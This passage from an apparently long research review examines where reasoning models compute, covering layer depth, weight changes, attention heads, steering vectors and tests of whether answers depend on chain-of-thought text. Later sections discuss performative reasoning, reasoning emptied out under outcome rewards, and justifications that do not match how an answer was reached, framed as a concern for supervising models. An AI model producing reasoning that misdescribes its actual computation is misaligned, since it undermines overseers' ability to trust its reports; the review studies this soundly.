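| Size | Layers in the model | Cosine similarity | Logit-lens divergence | Logit-lens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 / 16 | 22 / 1 | 23 / 23 |
| 7B | 28 | 11 / 16 | 23 / 24 | 24 / 25 |
| 14B | 48 | 30 / 30 | 40 / 39 | 45 / 44 |
| 32B | 64 | 46 / 42 | 57 / 55 | 59 / 58 |

They also ran two other benchmarks, HellaSwag, where the model picks the sensible continuation of a short text, and the 2024 AIME. That makes 36 comparisons between a base model and its distilled version, and in 33 of them the two depths differ by at most two layers. The direction of the difference is not consistent across sizes: at 14B and 32B the distilled model is usually a layer or two shallower and never deeper, while at 7B it is as deep or deeper.

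The three exceptions are all on GSM8K. The strangest is the 1 in the top row, which would mean that the distilled 1.5B model finishes its substantive work at layer 1 of 28. On the same problems the overlap measure gives layer 23, and on AIME the divergence measure gives layer 24. The divergence probably dipped below the halfway mark near the bottom of the network and triggered the rule early. Hu and colleagues say that their measures show some instability, especially the logit-lens ones. The three definitions also disagree. For the 14B base model they place the end of the substantive work at layer 30, 40 or 45 of 48, so we can compare two models by one definition but shouldn't rely heavily on any single number.

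Hu and colleagues conclude that distilled models don't compute more deeply per token, and that their gains probably come from reasoning over longer text. The evidence for these models supports the first conclusion well. The second is an inference by elimination, and it overlooks the possibility that a model does better computation in the same number of layers. Two networks with an effective depth of 30 layers can compute quite different things in those layers. Distillation could, for example, have made the 14B model more accurate on 47 × 8 without changing its effective depth.

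It is also unclear how sensitive these measures are. Effective depth barely differs between HellaSwag and competition mathematics, even within one model. Perhaps models don't use more layers on harder problems, which would fit what Csordás and colleagues found. But these figures are averages, and most tokens in a worked solution are routine. A few demanding tokens, such as a digit that depends on a carry, could use many more layers without shifting the average. Csordás and colleagues therefore took the maximum over tokens in the layer-skipping test. Hu and colleagues did the same and also saw no difference between base and distilled models on that test. This is somewhat reassuring, though they only compared plots and did not quantify the results.

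The evidence counts against the idea that distilled models reason better because they use more of their layers. It doesn't show whether the models now write out steps they used to compute in their layers or only add new steps in text.

### Which weights move

Hu and colleagues' reasoning models were all trained by imitation. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning changes far fewer weights than imitation does. They compared published models from before and after training to measure the share of weights that stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Across ten models, the share ranged from 68.5% to 96%, although six of them had learned from fixed sets of rated answers and only four from their own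 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given text, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

The few changed weights were spread across the model rather than concentrated in a block that handles reasoning. A similar small share of the weights changed in nearly every weight matrix in every layer, and only the normalisation layers stayed almost untouched. The changes to each matrix were also close to full rank, so they can't be described as a shift along a few directions.

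Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. In the run that used PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, the new model scored 72.2% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained model. More than 90% of its weights matched those of the fully trained model, and all of them matched under a looser tolerance. The other weights evidently contributed little to what the model learned.

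A weight counts as "unchanged" if its two stored values differ by at most 0.00001. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a low-precision format in which neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so a weight can change by less than that during training and look unchanged in the saved model. The count therefore partly reflects how small the updates were. Also, 14% of a model the size of R1-Zero is tens of billions of weights, more than enough to alter any particular circuit. A small overall change makes it less likely that training replaced the old machinery wholesale, but it is weak evidence about whether the part that multiplies changed.

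Mukherjee and colleagues also found sparse updates when a model did supervised fine-tuning on its own answers, filtered for quality, so sparsity may not depend on whether training uses reward or imitation. They conjecture that it depends mostly on whether the training text resembles what the model would have written anyway. Common methods for keeping a model close to its starting point, such as a penalty for diverging from it, made little difference. If they are right, distillation should cause larger changes, because its training text comes from another model.

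### New attention heads

Counting weights doesn't show what a model does with them. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared circuits instead, mostly in small Qwen models. For each model, they used pairs of texts with the same problem but differently worded answers, estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in output, and kept the 5,000 strongest connections as the circuit. They looked for "emergent" attention heads, which appear in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline model's.

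After distillation, the circuit had many new attention heads. It also kept about two-thirds of the baseline's attention heads and all of its feed-forward blocks. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5B model on reasoning text themselves and traced its circuit every 100 steps. About half of the new heads had appeared by step 100, and most of the new heads lasted to the end of training.

Park and colleagues trained the same starting model with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero. This time, attention heads were added to the circuit and removed again roughly in step with the reward, and the final set was small. The contrast with fine-tuning was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO activated many more heads after step 500. Park and colleagues suggest that this model started out weaker at mathematics and needed broader changes, but they present the link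 only as a correlation.

Taken at face value, imitation adds parts to a model, while reinforcement learning adjusts a few existing ones, which would fit the weight counts. However, some of the heads that differ may handle a chattier register rather than problem solving, because Park and colleagues traced each model on its own style of opening. The baseline's answers begin with phrases like "To determine the" or with a plan to use Python, while the distilled models' answers begin with phrases like "Okay, so I have this problem". In addition, the baselines for the distilled models were the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models, whereas DeepSeek-AI had started from the plain base models, so part of the difference may come from the instruction tuning.

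To test whether the emergent heads matter, Park and colleagues set the outputs of about five to ten at a time to zero. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the baseline's circuit and with heads from a circuit for trivia questions. The scores below are percentages for the distilled models on the 2024 AIME and on AMC, an easier American competition.

| Heads switched off | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME | 7B, AMC |
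|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Baseline-only heads | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues report that performance consistently drops without the reasoning heads, citing a fall from 30.0 to 26.6. But the test has 30 problems, so the fall is from nine correct answers to eight. In the 7B model, the AIME score rose from 40.0 to 53.3, or from 12 problems to 16, when they removed these heads. They take results like this to mean that some heads can interfere with a model's reasoning, but noise is a simpler explanation. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, their difference has a standard error of about 13 points, which is as large as the rise. The score also rose by a similar amount whichever group of heads they removed, so the 40.0 may just have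 been an unlucky run.

In the 1.5B results, removing the baseline-only heads lowered the AMC score more than removing the reasoning heads did, and removing the trivia heads reduced every score to zero. Setting a head to zero also deletes any constant output that later layers depend on, so a collapse may only mean that the network broke. Park and colleagues also tested replacing each head's output with its average on AMC. Removing either the reasoning heads or the baseline-only heads this way lowered the score from about 60 to about 50.

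They also scaled the output of heads up and down instead of switching them off. In the starting model, a 30% increase in the output of a group of heads from an early GRPO checkpoint raised the MATH score from 56 to 60, while halving the same heads' output raised it to 63. It is hard to assign these heads a function when increasing and decreasing their output both improve the score. The tracing results, though flawed, are better evidence of a contrast between the two kinds of training than these interventions are.

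Park and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B's circuits with thinking on and off. They found many more heads in the thinking-off circuits and no heads unique to the thinking-on circuits. They call the extra heads compensatory. We would expect this pattern if single passes have to do more when the long text is missing. But the two modes again involve different text, and the model can still write steps with thinking off. Switching off some of the extra heads raised the AIME score from 30.0 to 36.6, or by two problems, so those heads don't seem to have been essential on a first attempt.

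### An old signal with a new use

Training can also change how a model uses a representation it already has. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a reasoning model drops one approach and tries another. Their reasoning model was the 8B Llama that DeepSeek-AI distilled from R1.

They collected 300 of its solutions and had GPT-4o mark the places where it backtracked. Then they ran the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, over the same text and recorded its activations at layer 10 of 32, at positions about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. From these they computed

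direction = average activation shortly before a backtrack − average activation overall

Steering means adding such a direction to a model's activations while it writes. When Ward and colleagues steered the distilled model with the direction from the base model, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" far more often. A direction from the distilled model's own activations had about as strong an effect, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

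When the base model processes reasoning that is about to change course, its activations already carry some kind of signal, but that signal doesn't lead to backtracking in the base model. Distillation seems to have taught the model to backtrack in response to it.

It is unclear what the direction represents. It doesn't simply make words like "wait" more likely, since it has no notable overlap with their output vectors. It is also present through much of the text, whether or not the model backtracks nearby, and Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several triggers for backtracking. They detected backtracking by counting two words, which is a rough measure, though they checked it against human and GPT-4o judgements. They also compared only one pair of models, both fairly small.

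Relocation, addition and replacement don't describe this case very well. The base model's representation survived, which is evidence against replacement, but studying only the base model would not have revealed what the signal would trigger after reasoning training.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

If base models already have most of the parts needed for reasoning, activating those parts at the right moments should make them reason. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried this with nine pairs of base and reasoning models, from 0.5B to 32B parameters. Four of the reasoning models are from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5 base models. Four are DeepSeek-AI's distilled models. The ninth, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, was trained first on written demonstrations and then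 by reinforcement learning.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the reasoning model's sentences into types. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on them, a small network that has to rebuild each average from at most three features on a short list. The lists they used had between 5 and 15 features. A language model then named each one from example sentences, with labels such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Numeric Calculation Steps".
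2. Find a steering vector for each type in the base model. They ran the base model over the reasoning model's text and picked out the tokens where its top guess differed from what the reasoning model had written. They then trained one vector per type so that adding it made the written token more likely. A second small network sets the strength of each push.
3. Let the base model write, with help. The reasoning model processes the same text alongside it. Where both would choose the same next token, that token stands. Where they differ, the autoencoder classifies the reasoning model's activation at that point, and the matching vector steers the base model's choice.

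They score this hybrid by the share of the accuracy gap that it closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) ÷ (reasoning model − base)

Three of the pairs start from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the cleanest comparison. On the set of 500 MATH problems they came out as follows:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
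| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% | 22.7% |

Across all model sizes and three benchmarks, recovery averages about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper's headline figure for distilled models is 11%, but the average is that high only if QwQ-32B counts as distilled; the four distilled pairs alone average 8.5%. The two smallest distilled pairs, including the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied, recover essentially nothing. This is consistent with Ward and colleagues' finding that their direction had no effect on the base model.

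Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, whereas distillation changes the behaviours themselves. The problem with the claim about reinforcement learning is that the hybrid relies on a fully trained reasoning model to check every token, rather than on a simple rule about timing. Whether reinforcement learning can also teach new steps is a question for controlled training experiments.

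Suppose the base model is multiplying 47 by 68 and is about to write 47 × 8 = 386. The reasoning model would write 376, so the two disagree at the middle digit, and the hybrid applies the vector for numeric calculation. The vector need not contain anything about 47 or 8. If the base model's second choice for the middle digit was 7, pushing it away from its first choice may be enough to fix the mistake. But the reasoning model's forward pass supplied the information that the first choice was wrong. If reinforcement learning had improved that model's arithmetic inside single passes, the hybrid would benefit in this way, and the benefit would look like better timing.

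In response to a related worry, Venhoff and colleagues argue that the steering is too limited to feed in the answers, since the hybrid steers only about 5% to 12% of tokens for the models trained by reinforcement learning and has at most 15 vectors to do it with. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the steered tokens are exactly the ones where the two models disagree. If the hybrid copied the reasoning model's choice at each of them, it would reproduce the reasoning model's output word for word, and recovery would be 100%. The low share of steered tokens mainly shows that the two models agree most of the time.

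The ablations show that both the timing of the steering and the choice of vectors matter. With the full procedure, the 1.5B and 32B pairs both recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Steering at random positions reduced this to −8% for the 1.5B pair and 28% for the 32B pair. Random vectors at the right positions made the hybrid worse than the base model, and the trained vectors in a random order recovered 20% to 28% of the gap. A useful further control would be to take the base model's second choice wherever the two models disagree, without using any vectors.

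The choice of prompts also inflates the recovery figures. The base models and hybrids got a bare question-and-answer prompt, while the reasoning models were told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the steering, not the prompt. But the bare prompt lowers W₀, the base model's accuracy with written reasoning, and a better prompt alone would probably have closed some of the gap that steering recovered.

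The contrast between the two kinds of training is better supported than the 76% figure. In the 32B rows of the table, the distilled model's hybrid had the same kind of help from a reasoning model, on nearly twice as many tokens, but closed only 15% of the gap. So a reasoning model's corrections are not enough. The vectors also have to work in the base model, and they work much better for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

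The distilled models may score low simply because their writing is so far from the base model's style that a short list of sentence types mostly captures style. For the 14B distilled model, 82% of the steering on the MATH problems used a vector for restating the problem and 17% used one for remarks about the model's own thinking, so almost none of it used vectors for mathematics. Venhoff and colleagues accept that low recovery could reflect the limits of their vectors. Recovery is also incomplete for the models trained by reinforcement learning. On MATH problems it falls from about 95% or more at 0.5B to between 49% and 60% at 7B and 32B, so close to half of the larger models' gain may come from something other than timing.

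Hu and colleagues measured effective depth only in distilled models, the group in which Venhoff and colleagues find the most change to the mechanisms. The depth result therefore suggests that a model can learn new ways of reasoning without spreading them over more layers. It doesn't show whether pure reinforcement learning changes effective depth. RLVR moves fewer weights, which could make a change in depth even less likely, but unlike imitation, it rewards any route to a correct answer, including deeper computation within a pass. Measuring depth in Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and R1-Distill-32B, which share a base model, would test this directly, but none of these studies reports that comparison.

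## Cutting and altering the reasoning text to see whether the answer depends on it

Researchers test whether a particular answer depended on the text before it by interfering with that text, because measurements of layers, weights and heads don't show this. They cut the text short and make the model answer, insert a mistake, reword the text, or have the model regenerate one sentence. Other researchers leave the text alone and look in the model's activations for an answer it has not yet written.

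### Cutting the text short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the truncation test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter chat model that predated reasoning models, and its chains of thought averaged four sentences. On eight multiple-choice tasks, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, asked the model to answer immediately, and recorded how often that answer matched the one it gave after the full chain.

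The summary score is the area above a curve showing how often the model's answer after cutting matches its original answer, so it is 0 if cutting never changes the answer. It was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 on the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Answers can depend on the reasoning text even when it barely improves accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-highest score, 0.26, although reasoning raised the model's accuracy by only one percentage point.

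In a second test, another model put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. One question asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the other model changed 24% to 20%, the original model computed 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. It evidently used the altered number. But multiple-choice questions can hide this dependence. The correct option is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is, and if the model had picked it, the test would have counted the answer as independent of the text.

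### Causal importance and sufficiency

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues turned truncation into a score they could follow through training. Suppose a model writes T tokens of reasoning and then an answer. Let pₖ be the probability it gives to that same answer if it has to answer after only k tokens, and p_T the probability after all of them. Then

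causal importance = average of JS(pₖ, p_T) over k = 1, …, T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here compares two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q) ÷ 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) ÷ 2

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. Take 47 × 68 again, with invented probabilities and four cuts instead of one per token:

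| Text so far ends with | Probability of 3196 | Divergence from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| 47 × 60 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| = 2820 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 47 × 8 = 376 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 2820 + 376 = 3196 | 0.95 | 0 |

The average is 0.36. If the model already gave 3196 a probability of 0.90 at the first three cuts, the average would be 0.005. The average also depends on what follows the answer. If the model then wrote an equal amount of text checking the answer, with the probability steady at 0.95, the average would halve to 0.18, even though the answer would depend just as much on the earlier steps.

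Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning contains enough to reach the answer. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and have GPT-4o-mini follow the remaining text twice, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. They call this measure permissive because a text can score 1 without containing every necessary step.

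During RLVR training on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can check, the causal importance of Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Much of the reasoning became empty. On a small sudoku, for example, the trained model restated the rules, wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers, and then gave its answer. Llama-3.2-3B, trained the same way on another number puzzle, eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from the prompt.

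### The same training with no reasoning

Yu and colleagues then repeated the training, changing only the prompt to their direct-answer prompt. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, the model that wrote reasoning had a final accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, that was on average 0.053 lower than that of the model that answered directly. On the other tasks, its final accuracy was 0.18 higher.

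On the first group of tasks, then, RLVR probably improved the forward passes that produce the answer, and the reasoning text contributed little. If any computation shifted on these tasks, it shifted from the text to those forward passes. On the second group, the text seems to have helped produce the answer.

Written reasoning could have helped on the first group too. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks with scores near zero and trained the model to imitate worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini before RLVR. With 512 solutions, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 for RLVR alone. Accuracy also ended well above the roughly 0.3 that RLVR alone reached. This is probably because the untrained model almost never wrote useful reasoning on these tasks, so RLVR had none to reinforce. Adding causal importance to the reward also raised causal importance, but with no clear change in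 accuracy. How much an answer depends on the text is therefore partly determined by training, not by the task alone.

These results come from small models, none larger than 7B. Yu and colleagues selected tasks on which Qwen2.5-3B started with middling accuracy, and most of the tasks are not mathematical. The model was also trained on 20,000 examples of a single kind of puzzle, which made it unusually likely to learn a shortcut. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 while accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56. MATH problems are closer to what full-size reasoning models are trained on, so this result may be the better guide to those models. Among the 40 puzzles, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

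### Long reasoning in larger models

Large reasoning models often write far more than their answers require. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measures the largest share of steps that can be cut from the end of a correct solution with the model still answering correctly. Across four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH problems, the share was always above 60%, and for QwQ-32B it was above 90%. On the hardest MATH problems it was between 46% and 85%. The paper attributes the extra steps to rewarding only the final answer, which doesn't discourage them. However, the removed steps may reappear in the visible answer, as in thinking-off modes.

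In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, the 671B DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they made the model answer. They also trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's final answer from its activations, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the text so far had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the demanded answers and the probe were accurate almost from the first step, long before a reader of the text could tell what the answer would be. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three measures started low and rose gradually. For R1, the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two sets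 was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227. Part of the gap on MMLU-Redux arises because the probe starts near its ceiling and has little room to improve.

A single pass can recall a fact, as expected for a task that takes few serial steps. Model size also matters. On the same factual questions, the probe's accuracy for a 1.5B model distilled from R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. How much a model depends on the text therefore varies with what it can do without the text, and a result for one model may not hold for a larger one.

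Even on GPQA-Diamond, much of the text comes after the answer has settled. Boppana and colleagues estimate that stopping R1 once the probe was 80% confident would have saved half the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds a similar pattern across three model families, in which the probability of the final answer often jumps within a single step and then stays almost fixed. Cutting the text or changing its numbers before that step affects the answer, but later steps often have no effect. An average over the whole text, such as the causal importance score, hides the difference between these two phases.

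### Rewriting one sentence

Cutting the reasoning short removes all later sentences, so this test can miss a sentence that affects the answer through them. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model continue reasoning, generating 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it. From the first set, they discarded continuations whose first sentence meant much the same as the original. They defined the sentence's counterfactual importance as the KL divergence between the two sets' distributions of final answers.

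One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The 14B model distilled from R1 first reasoned that five base-16 digits with four bits each make 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal. It got 419,430 and from that the correct answer, 19. Accuracy rose sharply at the thirteenth sentence under resampling, but not when the model had to answer immediately, because it had chosen a method but had not yet carried it out.

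Across 20 solutions, sentences that planned or expressed doubt had more effect on the final answer than sentences that calculated. When the model had to answer without reasoning further, the calculating sentences had the most effect. These findings are compatible because once the written reasoning includes a plan to convert to decimal, for example, the model will do the conversion in nearly every continuation. Removing one sentence of the conversion therefore changes little, even if the model couldn't answer without the result. Written reasoning thus seems both to store intermediate results and to commit the model to an approach.

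The study used only ten problems, which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On such problems, the model's choice of approach is especially likely to determine whether it succeeds.

### Altering the text and letting the model continue

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, disturbed the reasoning of nine open models at five points in each solution. They inserted a wrong step, a made-up fact, random characters or an unrelated Wikipedia passage, among other things, and let the model carry on. The models nearly always recovered, although von Recum and colleagues had kept only problems that every model could solve undisturbed.

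The models recovered by writing more text, so their recovery doesn't show that the text is unimportant. The Wikipedia passage lengthened the reasoning in all nine, by between 53% and 665%. After a wrong step, eight of the nine wrote between 9% and 32% more. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" became more frequent right after the disturbance. If someone changes 376 to 386 in the example and the model writes "wait, 47 × 8 is 376", its final answer will still be 3196. That answer may depend completely on the value the model corrected in the text.

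Paraphrasing the reasoning did more lasting damage than planting errors in it. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. In the newer models, however, paraphrasing the reasoning so far caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, and it shortened the rest of the reasoning in seven of the nine. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to under 8%, and von Recum and colleagues think the more confident style led the models to stop checking themselves. So wording can affect an answer by changing how much further work the model does, even if the wording carries no information about the problem.

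### Looking for the answer in the activations

Probing leaves the reasoning text unchanged, but a successful probe doesn't show that the model has decided on an answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model names a candidate answer, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. A probe may therefore be detecting only the next word.

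One experiment tested whether Qwen3.5-4B settles on an answer before writing it out, using puzzles with several candidate answers. At the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. A second probe, trying to read the final answer at the same token, was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. The final answer could not be read 16 tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but could be read 85.7% of the time one token before. On these puzzles, the probe found no sign of an answer settled in advance.

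The result doesn't hold in every setting. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, using a probe that could draw on all the reasoning so far, and it predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the next candidate. That setting resembles the one in *Reasoning Theater*, so the early answers reported there are probably real. But the model, the task and the type of probe all changed at once, so Han and colleagues can't tell which change reversed the result.

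Other probing studies also suggest that how much a model works out before writing depends on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tries to predict a model's yes-or-no answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning starts. It averages the activations separately for questions the model will answer yes and no, then uses the difference between the averages to classify new questions. Han and colleagues cite it as evidence that models sometimes commit to an answer before they write anything. By contrast, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that activations during reasoning mostly contain limited information about the text to come. They predict the next two tokens fairly well, but predict later ones mainly on tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern.

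A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) goes further by copying activations from a model's reasoning into a run in which it answers directly. On average, 17% of the copied states produced the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B, so only a minority of the states that arise during reasoning are enough to correct a direct answer.

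### Answers with two sufficient causes

Suppose a model still answers 3196 after a cut that removes 47 × 8 = 376. Perhaps it never used the written value. It is also possible that the model normally reads 376 from the text and can work it out in a single pass when the text is missing. In that case the answer is overdetermined, because either route would be enough to produce it. Switching a model's thinking off altogether runs into the same problem. Cutting the text and changing a value in it, done on the same problem, can help to separate the possibilities:

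| Answer after the cut | Answer after changing 376 to 386 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3196 | 3196 | The model ignores the written value, or notices the error and corrects it |
| 3196 | 3206 | The model uses the text when it is there but can manage without it |
| Wrong | 3206 | The answer depends on the text |
| Wrong | 3196 | The model corrects the error, or the cut itself threw it off |

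Lanham and colleagues tried both cutting the reasoning and planting mistakes in it on the same eight tasks, and the mistakes changed answers more than the cuts did on all of them. On MMLU, for example, the score was 0.21 for mistakes and 0.12 for cuts. We would expect this if some answers were overdetermined. However, after planting a mistake they had the model write the rest of the reasoning afresh, and a fresh continuation can end in a different answer even without a mistake. Ruling this out would require having the model rewrite the ending from the same point with the original sentence left in place.

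Resampling has a similar problem, since a model may reach the same result by another path or write the missing sentence later. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully address this. A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025), resamples repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is to removal.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an answer depends on the text when it changed only because the input was unfamiliar to the model. Reasoning models learn to finish their reasoning and rarely encounter reasoning that breaks off in the middle. In *Reasoning Theater*, the probes for the distilled models improved as the reasoning went on, while the answers demanded partway through stayed about equally accurate. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the unnatural prompt may be the cause. If so, demanded answers understate what smaller models have already worked out, and truncation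 overstates how much they need the rest of the text. Altering steps can disrupt the model even more, which is partly why *LIFT* (2025) uses truncation. Resampling carries the least risk of this mistake because the model writes all the text itself.

Unfamiliar input can therefore raise a causal importance score, and overdetermination can lower it. Overdetermination is unlikely to explain the low scores on many tasks in Yu and colleagues' experiment, because the text contained no intermediate results for the model to read, and training without reasoning worked about as well. When large models answer factual questions, the text often does contain relevant steps, so an early answer shows only that the model could have answered without them.

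### Dependence and accurate description

None of these tests directly measures whether the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer, as Lanham and colleagues note about their own tests. Reasoning written after the answer is settled may still be accurate, and reasoning that affects the answer may be misleading. Dependence is what matters for the question of where computation happens, but someone who reads the text to supervise a model also needs the description to be accurate.

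Yu and colleagues print an example from their MATH training in which the written reasoning is wrong but the answer is right. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model instead described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, two of whose corners lie outside the region, and computed ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The text accurately records how the model reached its answer if the model got 4.5 from the triangle, but not if it had already settled on 4.5 and fitted a triangle to it. Making the model answer just before it describes the triangle would help to distinguish these two cases.

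## Accuracy with written reasoning allowed and withheld

To see how reasoning training changed a model's single passes, we need all four scores in the comparison: D₀ and D₁ for direct answers, and W₀ and W₁ for answers with written reasoning. Developers routinely publish scores with written reasoning. Direct-answer scores are much rarer, and some figures that look like direct-answer scores are not.

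### What thinking-off mode leaves in

Hybrid models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 can run with thinking on or off. With thinking off, the prompt template starts the model's reply with an empty reasoning block, as though the model had already finished thinking, but the visible answer usually still contains written steps. On the set of 500 MATH problems, *Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average thinking-off lengths of 718 tokens for the 7B model distilled from R1 and 898 for Qwen3-30B, whereas a direct answer to 47 × 68 takes four tokens. With thinking off, the two models got 68.2% and 87.2% of the problems right, compared with 86.8% and 94.0% with thinking on.

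Models do far worse when they really have to answer immediately. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) tested ten open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters this way. On GSM8K, whose word problems are easier than those in MATH, scores ranged from 11.5% for Llama-3.1-8B to 46.7% for Qwen3.5-27B. On the February problems of a Harvard–MIT competition, no model scored above 8.5%.

Adding a single word can also partly undo the thinking-off setting. When Yang and colleagues added "Okay" after the empty block, Qwen3-8B's score on three years of AIME problems rose from 21.3% to 55.3%, about two-thirds of the way to the 71.6% it gets with thinking on. They attribute this to the training text, in which reasoning typically begins with "Okay". In a model trained on reasoning that began with "We need", later tokens attended mostly to "We".

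### Thinking leakage

A model with thinking off can still reason in its visible answer, so a higher thinking-off score doesn't show that its single forward passes improved. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with thinking off. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. But its visible answers also grew from an average of 2,700 tokens to 7,200 and contained ten times as many expressions like "wait" and "let me check". Zhu and colleagues call this thinking leakage and attribute most of the gain to the model doing in its visible answer what it could already do with thinking on.

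| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length before / after training, tokens | 2,500 / 4,700 | 3,000 / 6,300 | 2,700 / 7,200 |
| Reflective expressions per answer, before / after | 1.2 / 3.3 | 2.1 / 9.5 | 1.3 / 13.0 |
| Shift towards thinking-on activations | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Original model's accuracy with thinking on | 43% | 69% | 74% |

For the third row, they ran a fixed set of answers through the models and averaged the activations at the middle layer. Let v be the difference that turning thinking on makes in the original model, and δ the difference that training makes with thinking off. Then

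shift = (δ · v) ÷ (v · v)

A shift of 0 means no movement in the thinking-on direction, and 1 means as much movement as the switch produces. Every run uses the same text, so the shift isn't just a side effect of the trained model writing different text.

A model could more closely resemble the same model with thinking turned on without that resemblance explaining its accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues intervened at three levels.

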